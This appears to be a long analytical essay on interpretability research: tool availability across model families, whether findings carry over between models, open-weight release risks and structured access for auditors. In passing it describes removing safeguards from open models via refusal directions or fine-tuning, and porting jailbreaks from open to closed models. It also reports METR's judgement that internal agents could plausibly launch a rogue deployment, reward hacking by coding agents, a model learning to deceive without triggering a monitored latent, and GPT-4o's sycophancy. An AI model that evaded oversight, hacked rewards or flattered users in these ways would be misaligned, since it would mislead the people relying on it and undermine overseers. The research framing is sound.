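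There seems to be no comparable count of how often interpretability papers use GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. *Modelpedia* gives only a partial picture. Its top three are Llama, GPT and Mistral, and most of its findings concern a single model. Gemma may be missing from the top three because many of the papers were probably written before Gemma Scope came out.

The supply of tools is easier to count. In November 2026, Neuronpedia listed 43 models:

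| Family or developer | Models listed |
|---|---|
| Gemma | 21 |
| Qwen | 12 |
| Llama | 3 |
| OpenAI's models, including GPT-2 | 3 |
| Olmo | 2 |
| Pythia | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 |

Gemma and Qwen together make up 77% of the list. The site counts each size and each base or chat version separately, so a developer with many versions looks more important than it may be to researchers. Ten of the 21 Gemma models are versions of Gemma 3. The list shows which models have ready-made tools, and these may be quite different from the models researchers use most.

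Some papers use old models long after newer ones are available. *HalluSAE*, which appeared in April 2026, used Gemma 2 even though Google had released SAEs for Gemma 3 four months before, although the work may well have started earlier. Researchers were still publishing on GPT-2 in November 2026, more than seven years after its release. But such papers could be a shrinking minority, and only a full count of publications would show whether they are.

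### Signs that the ties are loose

Graichen and colleagues found that next-word prediction models took over from BERT in later years. SAE research has moved to new models faster. After the early work on Pythia, the engineer Joseph Bloom released *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, and the collections for Gemma, Llama and Qwen followed between July 2024 and May 2026.

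Neuronpedia also hosts SAEs from universities, non-profits and individuals, not just companies, for models including gpt-oss and Olmo 3. David Chanin alone is credited with collections for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Qwen2.5 and Olmo 3. His collections are usually much smaller than Google's, but researchers can now get a usable SAE for a model family without its developer's support.

The range of collections makes it easier to study several families at once. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) covers six models, including versions of GPT-2, Gemma and Llama, using SAEs from three groups of developers. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) focuses on Gemma 3 and Gemma Scope 2 to check tools that people actually use, then repeats the work on Llama. Neither study would have been practical for most groups if they had needed to train every SAE themselves.

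The software is also beginning to support more models. According to Chanin and colleagues, since January 2026 Anthropic's library for drawing attribution graphs has worked with any model in Transformers, the most widely used library for open-weight models, once the user writes a short description of the model's parts. Someone still has to train transcoders for the new model, so the supply of transcoders, rather than the software, now limits which families researchers can study this way.

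Researchers therefore seem able to leave a particular model family when they have a reason to, but it is harder to leave the group of families that have good tools. A researcher can move from Gemma to Qwen in days, whereas a model with no SAEs, descriptions or earlier results may never be anyone's first choice.

### When a shared model is useful

Some concentration of research on the same models helps. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) compares small GPT-2 to the white mice of biology, because it is small, cheap and easy to control. Mice are useful partly because thousands of people have studied them. When two groups studying the same model disagree, they can look for the mistake in each other's methods, because the disagreement can't come from a difference between models.

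A shared model is most useful for testing methods. If earlier work has established which parts of GPT-2 complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", researchers can check whether a new method finds the same parts. GPT-2's age and weakness matter little here, because the researchers are testing the method rather than studying GPT-2.

A shared model is a poor basis for claims about language models in general, because nobody chose it to be representative. As *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out, most available models exist because of particular research or commercial interests. A model is also more likely to get free SAEs if its developer has an interpretability team, and having such a team has nothing to do with how dangerous or typical the model is. The field would do well to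 keep one or two standard models for testing methods, and to expect any safety claim to come with results from at least one other model family.

### Did Gemma Scope keep SAE research going?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of SAE research in March 2025 but released a much larger collection of free tools nine months later. Critics could reasonably suspect that these tools kept outsiders working on a method the team had begun to leave.

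Researchers wanted SAEs before Gemma Scope came out. In July 2024, a few weeks before the release, Neel Nanda called SAEs one of the most promising tools in the field in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, and noted that all the SAE papers he recommended had come out within the past year. Nanda leads the team that was about to release Gemma Scope, so he was not a neutral judge. But Anthropic, OpenAI and several independent researchers were also working on SAEs by then, and people were already downloading Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2.

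Demand in 2025 is harder to interpret. McDougall and colleagues say they built the second collection in response to "a surge of recent work using SAEs". They also say the first collection had enabled good research, so it may have caused part of the surge. Another part came from Anthropic, whose circuit-tracing work on Claude made transcoders popular and did not depend on Google's tools.

Research on syntax suggests that researchers can drop a popular method quickly. In 2022 Yonatan Belinkov published an influential critique of probing, then a dominant method. Graichen and colleagues counted 27 probing studies of BERT-like models in 2022 and 11 in 2023. The critique can't explain the whole drop, because the total number of studies in their review also fell after 2022. If SAE research did not fall similarly after the critical results of early 2025, one possible reason is the availability of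 free SAE collections. Another is that researchers still found SAEs useful for exploration, which those results had not ruled out.

SAEs have not crowded out other methods, at least in how researchers describe the field. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, devotes about 16 of its roughly 120 pages to SAEs and related methods. The rest covers subjects such as probes, circuits, training data and models that describe their own activations. Neuronpedia began with displays of individual units and latents, and now also features tools that do not use SAEs, including Anthropic's natural language autoencoders.

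Gemma Scope probably influenced which models people studied more than whether they used SAEs. Without it, someone set on using SAEs could have trained a few on Gemma, used Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs, or waited three months for Llama Scope. Gemma Scope probably did prolong some SAE work by making it easier to start, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

### What data would settle it

A simple count of papers would be misleading. If SAE papers use Gemma more than other papers do, Gemma Scope could have led Gemma users to try SAEs, but it is equally possible that people who had already decided to use SAEs chose Gemma because SAEs were available for it.

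Someone could separate the two by following research groups that chose their model before July 2024. The table shows possible results.

| Groups (invented numbers) | Used SAEs in the year before Gemma Scope | Used SAEs in the year after |
|---|---|---|
| Already working on Gemma | 10% | 40% |
| Already working on Mistral | 10% | 25% |

SAE use rose by 15 percentage points among the Mistral groups, which is a rough measure of general enthusiasm for the method. The effect of having a free collection for one's own model would be:

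(40 − 10) − (25 − 10) = 15 percentage points

The estimate would be too low if some Mistral groups had moved to Gemma to use the free SAEs, so the study would have to record which groups changed models. It would also need to check that SAE use had been rising at the same rate in both sets of groups before the release. The same study could test whether Gemma Scope prolonged SAE work by continuing past March 2025 and comparing how quickly each set stopped using SAEs.

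Gemma 4 offers another test, because Neuronpedia's November 2026 list has no collection from Google for it. If released tools kept interpretability researchers with Gemma, those researchers should take up Gemma 4 more slowly than they took up Gemma 3 after December 2025, relative to how fast everyone else adopted each model. If those who do move to Gemma 4 mostly use probes and other methods that need little compute, that would suggest many people had been using SAEs because trained ones were freely available.

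## Do findings on released models hold for other models?

A researcher who finds an attention head in Pythia-1.4B that copies names has learned something about one trained model. Readers usually also want to know whether the head would be there if EleutherAI trained the model again, whether larger Pythia models or Llama models have one too, and whether the finding applies to the closed systems people use every day. Each of these questions needs its own evidence.

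| The finding should also hold for | What changes | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Another training run with a new seed | Starting weights and order of the data | The same result in several repeated runs |
| Other sizes in the family | Size, and often the amount of training text | The same result, or a steady trend, at three or more sizes |
| Other families | Data, architecture, training recipe and the way the model splits text into tokens | The same result in models from several developers, with controls in each |
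| The strongest deployed systems | All of these, plus far more computing and more training after the base stage | A test on the deployed system itself |

### Another run of the same recipe

The repeated Pythia runs showed that average scores are stable across seeds but individual answers vary. The models' internals can also vary between seeds. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) used the seeds of the 14-million-parameter Pythia to study how models learn to tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words. The skill developed in much the same way in every run, but the key attention heads were in different layers.

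Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how closely every attention head in a model matched heads in other training runs of the same design. They trained 26 small designs, with 50 runs of most designs and five of the largest, which had 124 million parameters. For each head in one run, they found the most similar head in the same layer of every other run, comparing where the heads attended on 100 prompts. In one eight-layer model, the average score was 1.0 (a perfect match) in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. Middle layers generally matched worst, and the mismatch grew with deeper models and longer prompts.

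The residual stream was much more stable than the heads, so findings about a direction in the residual stream are safer to generalise than findings about a particular head. Bali and colleagues also found that weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small, made the heads considerably more stable. Most released models come from a single training run, so researchers usually can't check how stable these components are in the model they care about.

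### Larger models in the same family

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) removed attention heads from three sizes each of Pythia and Qwen2.5, starting with the most important, and counted how many removals it took for each model to lose 80% of its ability at a task. A low count means the ability depends on few heads.

For facts that all three Pythia models knew, the circuit had 135 heads at 160 million parameters, 50 at 1.4 billion and 93 at 6.9 billion. Someone who tested only the two smaller models would have concluded that the circuit shrinks as models grow. In Qwen2.5, the most important head for the John-and-Mary task was in layer 23 of the smallest model but in the first layer of the other two.

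The problem is milder for refusal directions. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, added each model's own refusal direction to its activations and checked whether the model began to refuse harmless requests. Adding the direction halfway through the layers worked completely in the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In the 72-billion-parameter model, it had no effect there at any strength tested, but it worked completely three-quarters of the way through. A team that reused the layer setting from the smaller models would have wrongly reported that the finding didn't hold for the larger one.

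### When a second family gives a different answer

The best-known case of a finding failing to carry over between model families comes from research on mathematical reasoning. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Normally, the model writes several answers to a question, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The team instead decided which answers to reward by coin toss. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. Rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points.

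Shao and colleagues tested the same rewards on ten models. Rewards unrelated to correctness often helped the Qwen2.5 models but nearly always failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2. They also tested two published training methods that had shown good results on Qwen, and these mostly failed on other model families. Qwen had become the default model for this research, so several papers had drawn conclusions about training methods from Qwen alone.

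Their explanation is that training amplified a useful habit. Qwen2.5-Math often writes computer code while reasoning, although it can't run the code. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without were right 28.0% of the time. Spurious rewards raised the share with code from 65% to over 90%. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, the gain would have been:

before = 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 ≈ 49.4%

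after = 0.90 × 60.9 + 0.10 × 28.0 ≈ 57.6%

That is about 8 points. Even a complete switch to code would add just 11.5 points, so the habit seems to explain only part of the gain.

Another possible cause is contamination of the training data with the test questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

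In later work, random rewards also improved a model outside the Qwen family. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, gave random rewards to a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps in one version of the experiment, before the training became unstable. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model did not make similar gains. Chen and colleagues argue that a model benefits if it is already good at the task, whatever its family.

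Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, compared two OLMo 2 checkpoints to hold architecture and size fixed. One was from the end of the main training stage and the other from early in the next stage, which uses more carefully selected text. The team trained both on the same written answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the earlier checkpoint, that checkpoint's accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 points and the later checkpoint's by 4.5 points. The later checkpoint's best run rose from 13.5% to 80%, which was unusual given its average gain.

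Qwen and Llama models differ in many ways, including their behavior, training data and stage of training. Testing a second family showed that the first result was not general, but researchers needed fully open checkpoints to start separating the causes.

#### Circuits and tools

Venkatesh's comparison of Pythia and Qwen2.5 has the same difficulty. At similar sizes, the numbers of heads to remove were:

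| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name (John and Mary) | 2 | 1 |
| Continuing a repeated random sequence | 22 | 6 |
| Recalling facts known to every size in the family | 50 | 1 |

Venkatesh attributes the gap to grouped query attention, a design in which several heads share some of their weights. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the 12 heads in each layer share two sets of these weights, so removing one set affects six heads at once. In Pythia, every head has its own set, so part of the gap may come from how many heads each removal affects.

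The two families also differ in training data and recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges, and the fact questions had a different format for each family. Removing a head in the first layer could also damage the model in general, which would explain why the same layer mattered for both names and facts. The control removed a random middle-layer head, so it can't rule this out. The results are good evidence that a circuit map of Pythia may not apply to Qwen, but they are weak evidence about the cause.

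Other findings also vary by model family. *What, Where, and How* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model represents the structure of computer code in its early layers, while a Qwen model does so in its late layers. Transcoders beat SAEs on GPT-2 but not on Gemma 2. This difference is harder to interpret because the tools changed too. For Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues used JumpReLU, which may help SAEs more than transcoders, and their training settings differed from those of the GPT-2 study. Finding out whether the model made the difference would require training both tools on both models with the same recipe.

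### What does carry over between families

The broadest positive result comes from *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026), which compared how 23 base models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, arrange concepts. Because the activation vectors of two models can't be compared number by number, the researchers measured how similar each pair of words was within one model, then checked whether the same pairs were similar in another. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement stayed above 0.7 for most pairs of models at matching depths. Scrambling the contexts in which the words appeared lowered the agreement.

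Hu and colleagues also tested whether one model's activations could help predict another's. A prompt that asks about a word's sensory properties, for example, shifts the activations for that word. To predict the shift for a new word in Llama, they found words that shifted similarly in Qwen2.5-7B and averaged those words' shifts in Llama. The predictions for Llama, Gemma 2 and a Mistral model were clearly better than chance.

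This supports a fairly strong claim about everyday English concepts in base models, but it doesn't show that two models share a circuit or a latent, or that they behave alike. Findings on weak models may also carry over less well, because agreement with the strongest model in the set, measured on these shifts, rose much more clearly with exam scores (a correlation of 0.78) than with size (0.31, which could be chance). Hu and colleagues left Pythia out of that comparison because they had no exam scores for it.

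*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to safety. The researchers chose 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, and had language models write roughly two million short stories, each expressing one side of a pair. As in the refusal experiment on Qwen3, they used the difference in average activations to find a direction for each pair, this time in Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. In all three families, the directions picked out real examples of every concept in chats or web text, and adding them to the activations usually changed the model's answers as intended.

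The directions related to each other in similar ways in each family, but they promoted different words. The team listed the 20 words that each direction made most likely, and the lists from two models overlapped by about 0.028 on average. Two lists that shared one word would score 0.026, which is one shared word out of 39 distinct words. A label based on these words in one model may therefore be a poor guide to the same concept in another.

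#### Moving a tool from one model to another

Armstrong and colleagues tested whether a direction found in one model works when someone carries it into another. They used 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each pair, they ran both models on the same prompts and fitted a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's. They then passed the first model's refusal direction through the map, added the result to the second model's activations, and compared it with that model's own direction:

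recovery = (effect of carried direction − baseline) ÷ (effect of own direction − baseline)

Suppose a model refuses 2% of harmless requests normally, 92% with its own direction and 47% with the carried one. Recovery is then (47 − 2) ÷ (92 − 2) = 50%.

Average recovery was 54% when the map was fitted on ordinary questions. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the map's data raised it to 102%. Random directions recovered at most 1%, so the effect was specific to refusal. Model size and family made little difference once the data included these requests. A direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama worked in a 70-billion-parameter one.

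The 54% result comes from the more demanding test. Once the map's data include harmful and harmless requests, a researcher can use those requests to find the second model's own refusal direction directly, which gave 97% with the same 32 requests. The team accepts that transferring a refusal direction between models saves no work and is useful mainly as evidence that the models correspond. They also had to exclude target models with too little refusal to recover, such as Mistral-7B, which refused only 9% of harmful requests. The average therefore covers only models in which a refusal direction already works.

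The map also depends on the text used to fit it. When the team used only school mathematics questions, refusal recovery fell to 2%. Unsuitable text may also explain some earlier reports that models don't correspond. SAE latents and circuits remain untested, so the result doesn't show that a Gemma Scope latent has a counterpart in Llama.

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes an attempt to transfer a direction for emergent misalignment between four model families. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the transferred direction changed behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much. Such controls are important in this kind of work because without them this result would have looked like a success.

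### How far away are the strongest systems?

Multiplying parameters by training tokens gives a simple measure of how far apart models are in scale. The table uses the largest Llama 3.1 model as a reference point, although Meta released it in 2024 and newer models have overtaken it.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Parameters × tokens (largest Pythia = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Pythia | 12 billion | 300 billion | 1 |
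| Largest Olmicro (main stage) | 2.7 billion | 5.07 trillion | About 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | 8 trillion | 20 |
| Largest Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | About 1,750 |

Gemma 3, the newest family with a full set of Google's tools, goes up to 27 billion parameters, a fifteenth of the size of that Llama model. But size alone doesn't determine capability. The smallest Qwen2.5 model has half a billion parameters and scores 47.5% on MMLU, while the largest Pythia model scores around chance (25%). Qwen2.5 was trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, 60 times as many as Pythia.

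The leading open-weight models are much closer to the best closed models, trailing them by months. In early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI led the open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* But Neuronpedia's November list had no Moonshot models, so a researcher who wants ready-made SAEs has to use a much weaker model. One who wants a full training history usually has to use an even weaker one.

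There is little direct evidence that findings on released models hold for deployed systems. Researchers found a mechanism for recognising familiar names in Gemma 2, and Anthropic then described a similar one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Emergent misalignment appeared in GPT-4o and in open models with as few as half a billion parameters. These cases are encouraging, but nobody has taken a set of findings from small models and published the share that held in a closed one. Failures may also be less likely to be published. Venkatesh describes a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, as a partial success. The standard methods for finding circuits still worked, but the researchers only partly understood the components they found.

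### Which safety questions can small models address?

Small base models suit research on memorisation and data filtering, but researchers can't use them to study how a chat model refuses requests. Their current behaviour also doesn't show what later training will bring out. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo 2 checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on an arithmetic test. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one scored 8.5% and the best run from the other scored 55%. A safety test that finds no dangerous skill in two models could miss a similarly large difference in what further training would bring out.

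Scherbakov and colleagues' chat models, with 8 to 9 billion parameters, were capable enough to use as coding agents that could read and edit files, run tests, submit their work or give up. The team set two tasks that no honest solution could fully pass, because one had an impossible speed test and the other had a test that contradicted the instructions. As the agents repeatedly failed, the team tracked the 1,036 directions from turn to turn, including one for "reward hacking" (getting credit without solving the problem). They also studied long reasoning in Qwen3-8B, where directions related to uncertainty differed between correct and incorrect solutions.

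Experiments like these can show how pressure affects an agent built on a small model over a few dozen actions at most. They are weaker evidence about an agent that works for a day, or about several hundred agents that share information, because small models can't do either well enough to fail in the same ways.

Deception is the hardest case. A direction learned from stories may represent deception as a topic, since a model can represent a lying character without misleading anyone itself. To study real deception, researchers need a model that can track what a user believes and act on those beliefs over many turns. If a small model deceives users in this way, it shows that ordinary training can produce such behaviour. If it doesn't, the model may simply be too weak, so the result offers little reassurance about a stronger one.

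### How many families does a claim need?

Suppose an effect exists in only half of all model families. If a team picks families at random, the chance of seeing it every time is:

one family: 50%

three families: 0.5³ = 12.5%

five families: 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

Model families are not fully independent of one another. Mistral AI made its three Ministral 3 models from a larger Mistral model, and the Llama model that gained from random rewards had learned from a DeepSeek model. A team should therefore choose models from different developers and not count a model and its teacher as separate tests.

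How much evidence to require depends on the claim. One model family is enough to show that something can happen, as long as the result is repeatable. A claim about language models in general should be supported by results from at least three families by different developers, with more than one size in at least one of them and random controls in each. If the claim names a particular head or layer, it also needs results from several training runs. A claim about a particular closed system requires testing that system directly, because results from open families can't establish it, however many there are.

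Cost is a weak reason to study directions or probes in only one model family. Armstrong and colleagues ran all 11 models on two graphics cards, and Scherbakov and colleagues spent about $500 on their stories. SAEs and circuits take much more work to repeat, so papers about them will often have to make narrower claims.

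## Can releases do harm, and could restricted access replace them?

Outsiders could test the strongest AI systems directly if developers published the weights. Most leading developers don't, which *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) attributes to commercial concerns and growing worry about misuse. Interpretability tools could also do harm by helping companies build more capable models. How serious either harm is depends heavily on what a developer releases.

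### What does one more release add?

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies make possible. If criminals can already download a model that writes convincing scam emails, a second model that does it equally well adds almost no risk. The first downloadable model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would add a lot of risk, even if it scored only slightly higher on exams than competing models.

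In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions accumulate. Suppose a rule allows any release that adds up to 10% to the existing risk, and eight developers in turn each add 10%:

1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14

The total risk has more than doubled, even though every developer obeyed the rule. Regulators could instead compare each release with the risk at a fixed date, but then they might have to refuse the eighth developer because of risk the first seven added.

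Marginal risk is also hard to estimate. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that it is unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones.

A wrong estimate does more harm when a model's weights are open, because nobody can recall them. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Hugging Face can remove a harmful model from its site, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has a copy can keep using and sharing it.

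Open weights also make safeguards easier to remove. Companies run filters alongside closed models to block harmful requests, but someone running an open model can leave the filters out. Safeguards trained into the weights are only somewhat harder to remove. Their developers often report that these safeguards withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best have lasted only around several hundred training steps when other teams attacked them. People have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

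Filtering dangerous documents out of the training data, as in *Deep Ignorance*, is a more durable safeguard, although one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six of the reports mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, some in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing what hostile fine-tuning could do to its model, though others may have run such tests without reporting them.

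### Small models, SAEs and leading models

The smallest Pythia models, with 70 million parameters, add practically no risk, because anyone can download far better models for free. The main indirect risk is that attackers can develop a jailbreak on an open model and then use it on a closed one. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reports that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on open models. But attackers can use much better open models than Pythia for this purpose.

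Released SAEs save an attacker very little effort. They are useless without the model whose activations they describe. Someone who wants to stop an open model refusing requests could look for a refusal latent, but there are easier ways. Armstrong and colleagues found refusal directions with only 32 requests, and a short fine-tuning run would also work. The *Qwen-Scope* paper forbids using interpretability tools to interfere with a model's capabilities except for scientific research, but Alibaba can't see what people do with the files on their own computers.

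The case for caution is much stronger with leading open-weight models. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, links powerful open-weight models to many misuse incidents. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest ones takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits who can misuse them. This protection weakens if one well-equipped group removes the safeguards and shares the modified model.

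These are also the open models that safety researchers most need to study behaviour that weaker models don't show. DeepSeek R1, for example, let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the best of its time. Rules for leading models should take this benefit into account, and there is little reason to apply them to research suites. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models near the frontier so that it doesn't burden other open releases.

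### Do interpretability tools speed up AI development?

Qwen-Scope is a good test case because its makers present SAEs as tools for developing models. They argue that researchers have mostly used SAEs to describe finished models, and they demonstrate several other uses:

| Use | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing benchmarks | Record which latents each test activates | Ranked 17 tests by how repetitive they are, in close agreement (correlation 0.85) with a ranking based on 26 models' scores |
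| Detecting toxic text | Flag a text if any of a few chosen latents is active | F1 score above 0.90 in English (1 means no missed cases or false alarms) |
| Creating safety training data | Write examples that activate safety-related latents missing from existing data | 77.75% accuracy, compared with 71.75% for the same amount of ordinary data |
| Preventing unwanted Chinese in answers | Penalise Chinese-language latents during fine-tuning | Affected answers fell from 0.81% to 0.22% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model |
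| Preventing endless repetition | Use latents to provoke repetition, so that reinforcement learning can discourage it | Repetition fell much faster than with ordinary reinforcement learning in all three models tested |

The first use could save developers money. About 63% of the latents active on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics questions, were also active on MATH, a harder test, while only 10% of the latents active on MATH were also active on GSM8K. The team therefore suggests that developers who already use MATH can drop GSM8K with little loss.

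The safety training result is less clearly an improvement in safety. Its accuracy figure gives equal weight to two kinds of error:

accuracy = 100 − (% of harmful requests answered + % of harmless requests refused) ÷ 2

ordinary data: 100 − (22 + 34.5) ÷ 2 = 71.75

with the new examples: 100 − (24 + 20.5) ÷ 2 = 77.75

The whole gain came from refusing fewer harmless requests, which makes the model trained on the new examples a more useful product. But it also answered slightly more of the harmful requests, so it is not obviously safer.

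The team says the method does not improve general capability uniformly. In the repetition experiment, the largest model's score on a multilingual mathematics test rose from 76.56% to 82.40%, compared with 77.64% after ordinary reinforcement learning, but it became slightly worse at following instructions. The team had first tried using latents to steer the model towards better answers it could learn from, which proved harder than making a model fail in a chosen way. That attempt failed because steering could not produce correct reasoning over many steps and risked making the text less fluent.

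These results could be early signs that interpretability speeds up AI development. Cheaper testing lets a developer try more versions of a model, and a model with fewer obvious faults is easier to sell. If the methods improve, safety researchers who work on SAEs may be helping companies build stronger models sooner.

More hopefully, commercial uses may give developers a reason to keep making tools that safety researchers also need. Google DeepMind lowered the priority of SAE research after disappointing results on a safety task, but a company that uses SAEs to fix its products has a reason to train new ones for its next model. Outsiders could then use them to look for deception or hidden goals.

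The evidence so far somewhat favors the hopeful reading, because most of the demonstrated uses fix particular faults and do not make the model more capable overall. Alibaba could also have used the SAEs internally without releasing them, so the release adds only what outsiders do with them. But companies will mainly maintain the tools they need themselves. Qwen-Scope, for example, mostly covers base models, while much safety research needs chat models.

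Training a model to suppress a latent could also make that latent useless as a warning sign. If a developer penalised a "deception" latent, the model might learn to deceive without activating it. The Qwen team could check for stray Chinese by reading the answers, but deception is much harder to spot that way.

### The case for letting auditors look inside

Structured access is an alternative to releasing weights. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers but gives selected outsiders more access than ordinary customers get, sometimes including access to the model's internals.

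Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that a serious audit requires more than sending requests to a model. Auditors who can only send requests may find failures, but they can't show that the model has none, because there are too many possible requests to try.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. Even if thousands of answers show no difference, the next one might. With access to activations, the auditor can check whether a probe can detect the user's politics inside the model. If no probe can, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to the user's politics. This is stronger evidence than a set of answers, but it isn't proof, because the model may represent the information in a form that the probes miss.

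Auditors could study a model's internals without having a copy of its weights. Casper and colleagues describe a remote service that runs an auditor's program on the developer's computers. In principle, it allows fine-tuning, mechanistic interpretability and every other technique they list that requires access to a model's internals, except copying its parameters. Auditors could also write tests on a mock version of the model and send them to the developer to run on the real one, or work at the developer's offices under confidentiality agreements. On-site inspection is already used in the nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites.

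NDIF offers remote access to the internals of open-weight models, which means much of the necessary software exists. Security is harder, because someone who can read enough of a model's internals may be able to reconstruct some of its weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that even the probabilities a model gives to possible next words can reveal details of its size and design. They think companies can probably manage these risks with technical and legal safeguards, but how to build a fully flexible and secure service remains unsolved.

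### What outsiders could get in 2025 and 2026

Most outsiders got far less than this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists free API credits from Anthropic for safety researchers, typically worth $1,000, and a public fine-tuning service from OpenAI. It also says Anthropic gave one outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research, the same access as its employees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives examples of deeper access by the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, but calls access to model internals "highly limited".

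METR's work shows how valuable special access can be. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access that included the models' unedited written reasoning. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the companies shared private information about how they used the models. No open-weight release could have made this assessment possible, because it was about unreleased models and how particular companies used them.

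#### Who decides?

Under structured access, the developer usually chooses who can use a model, whereas a student can download an open model such as Qwen3 without asking anyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic extended access to Mythos to about 200 organisations, having considered the model too dangerous for the general public. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access, and that OpenAI was vetting security researchers for a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions. Both companies were selecting people to find weaknesses in software, not to study the models, but a safety research scheme run the same way would favour established organisations.

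#### Can others repeat the work?

Work done under structured access is much harder to check than experiments on downloaded weights, which anyone with a suitable computer can repeat. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of an Anthropic risk report that relied substantially on private evidence, including internal tests. METR marked where such evidence had influenced its own conclusions, but readers still have to trust METR and Anthropic. To make replication possible, Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers keep a model version available to outsiders after newer ones replace it.

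#### How long does access last?

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, about a quarter of that time.

Access can also end without warning. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, the US government issued a directive restricting access by foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Anthropic suspended access for all customers because the directive was difficult to follow. Researchers with downloaded weights could have carried on working.

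Governments could cut off the supply of new open models. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said he was very worried about losing access to Chinese models. Researchers could probably keep the copies they had, but those models would soon fall behind newer ones.

### Which research needs which arrangement?

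| Research question | Best arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How does a behaviour develop during training? | Fully open model suites | Researchers need to change the data and train again |
| Does an interpretability method work on several model families? | Open weights, with released SAEs where they help | Other groups must be able to repeat and criticise the work |
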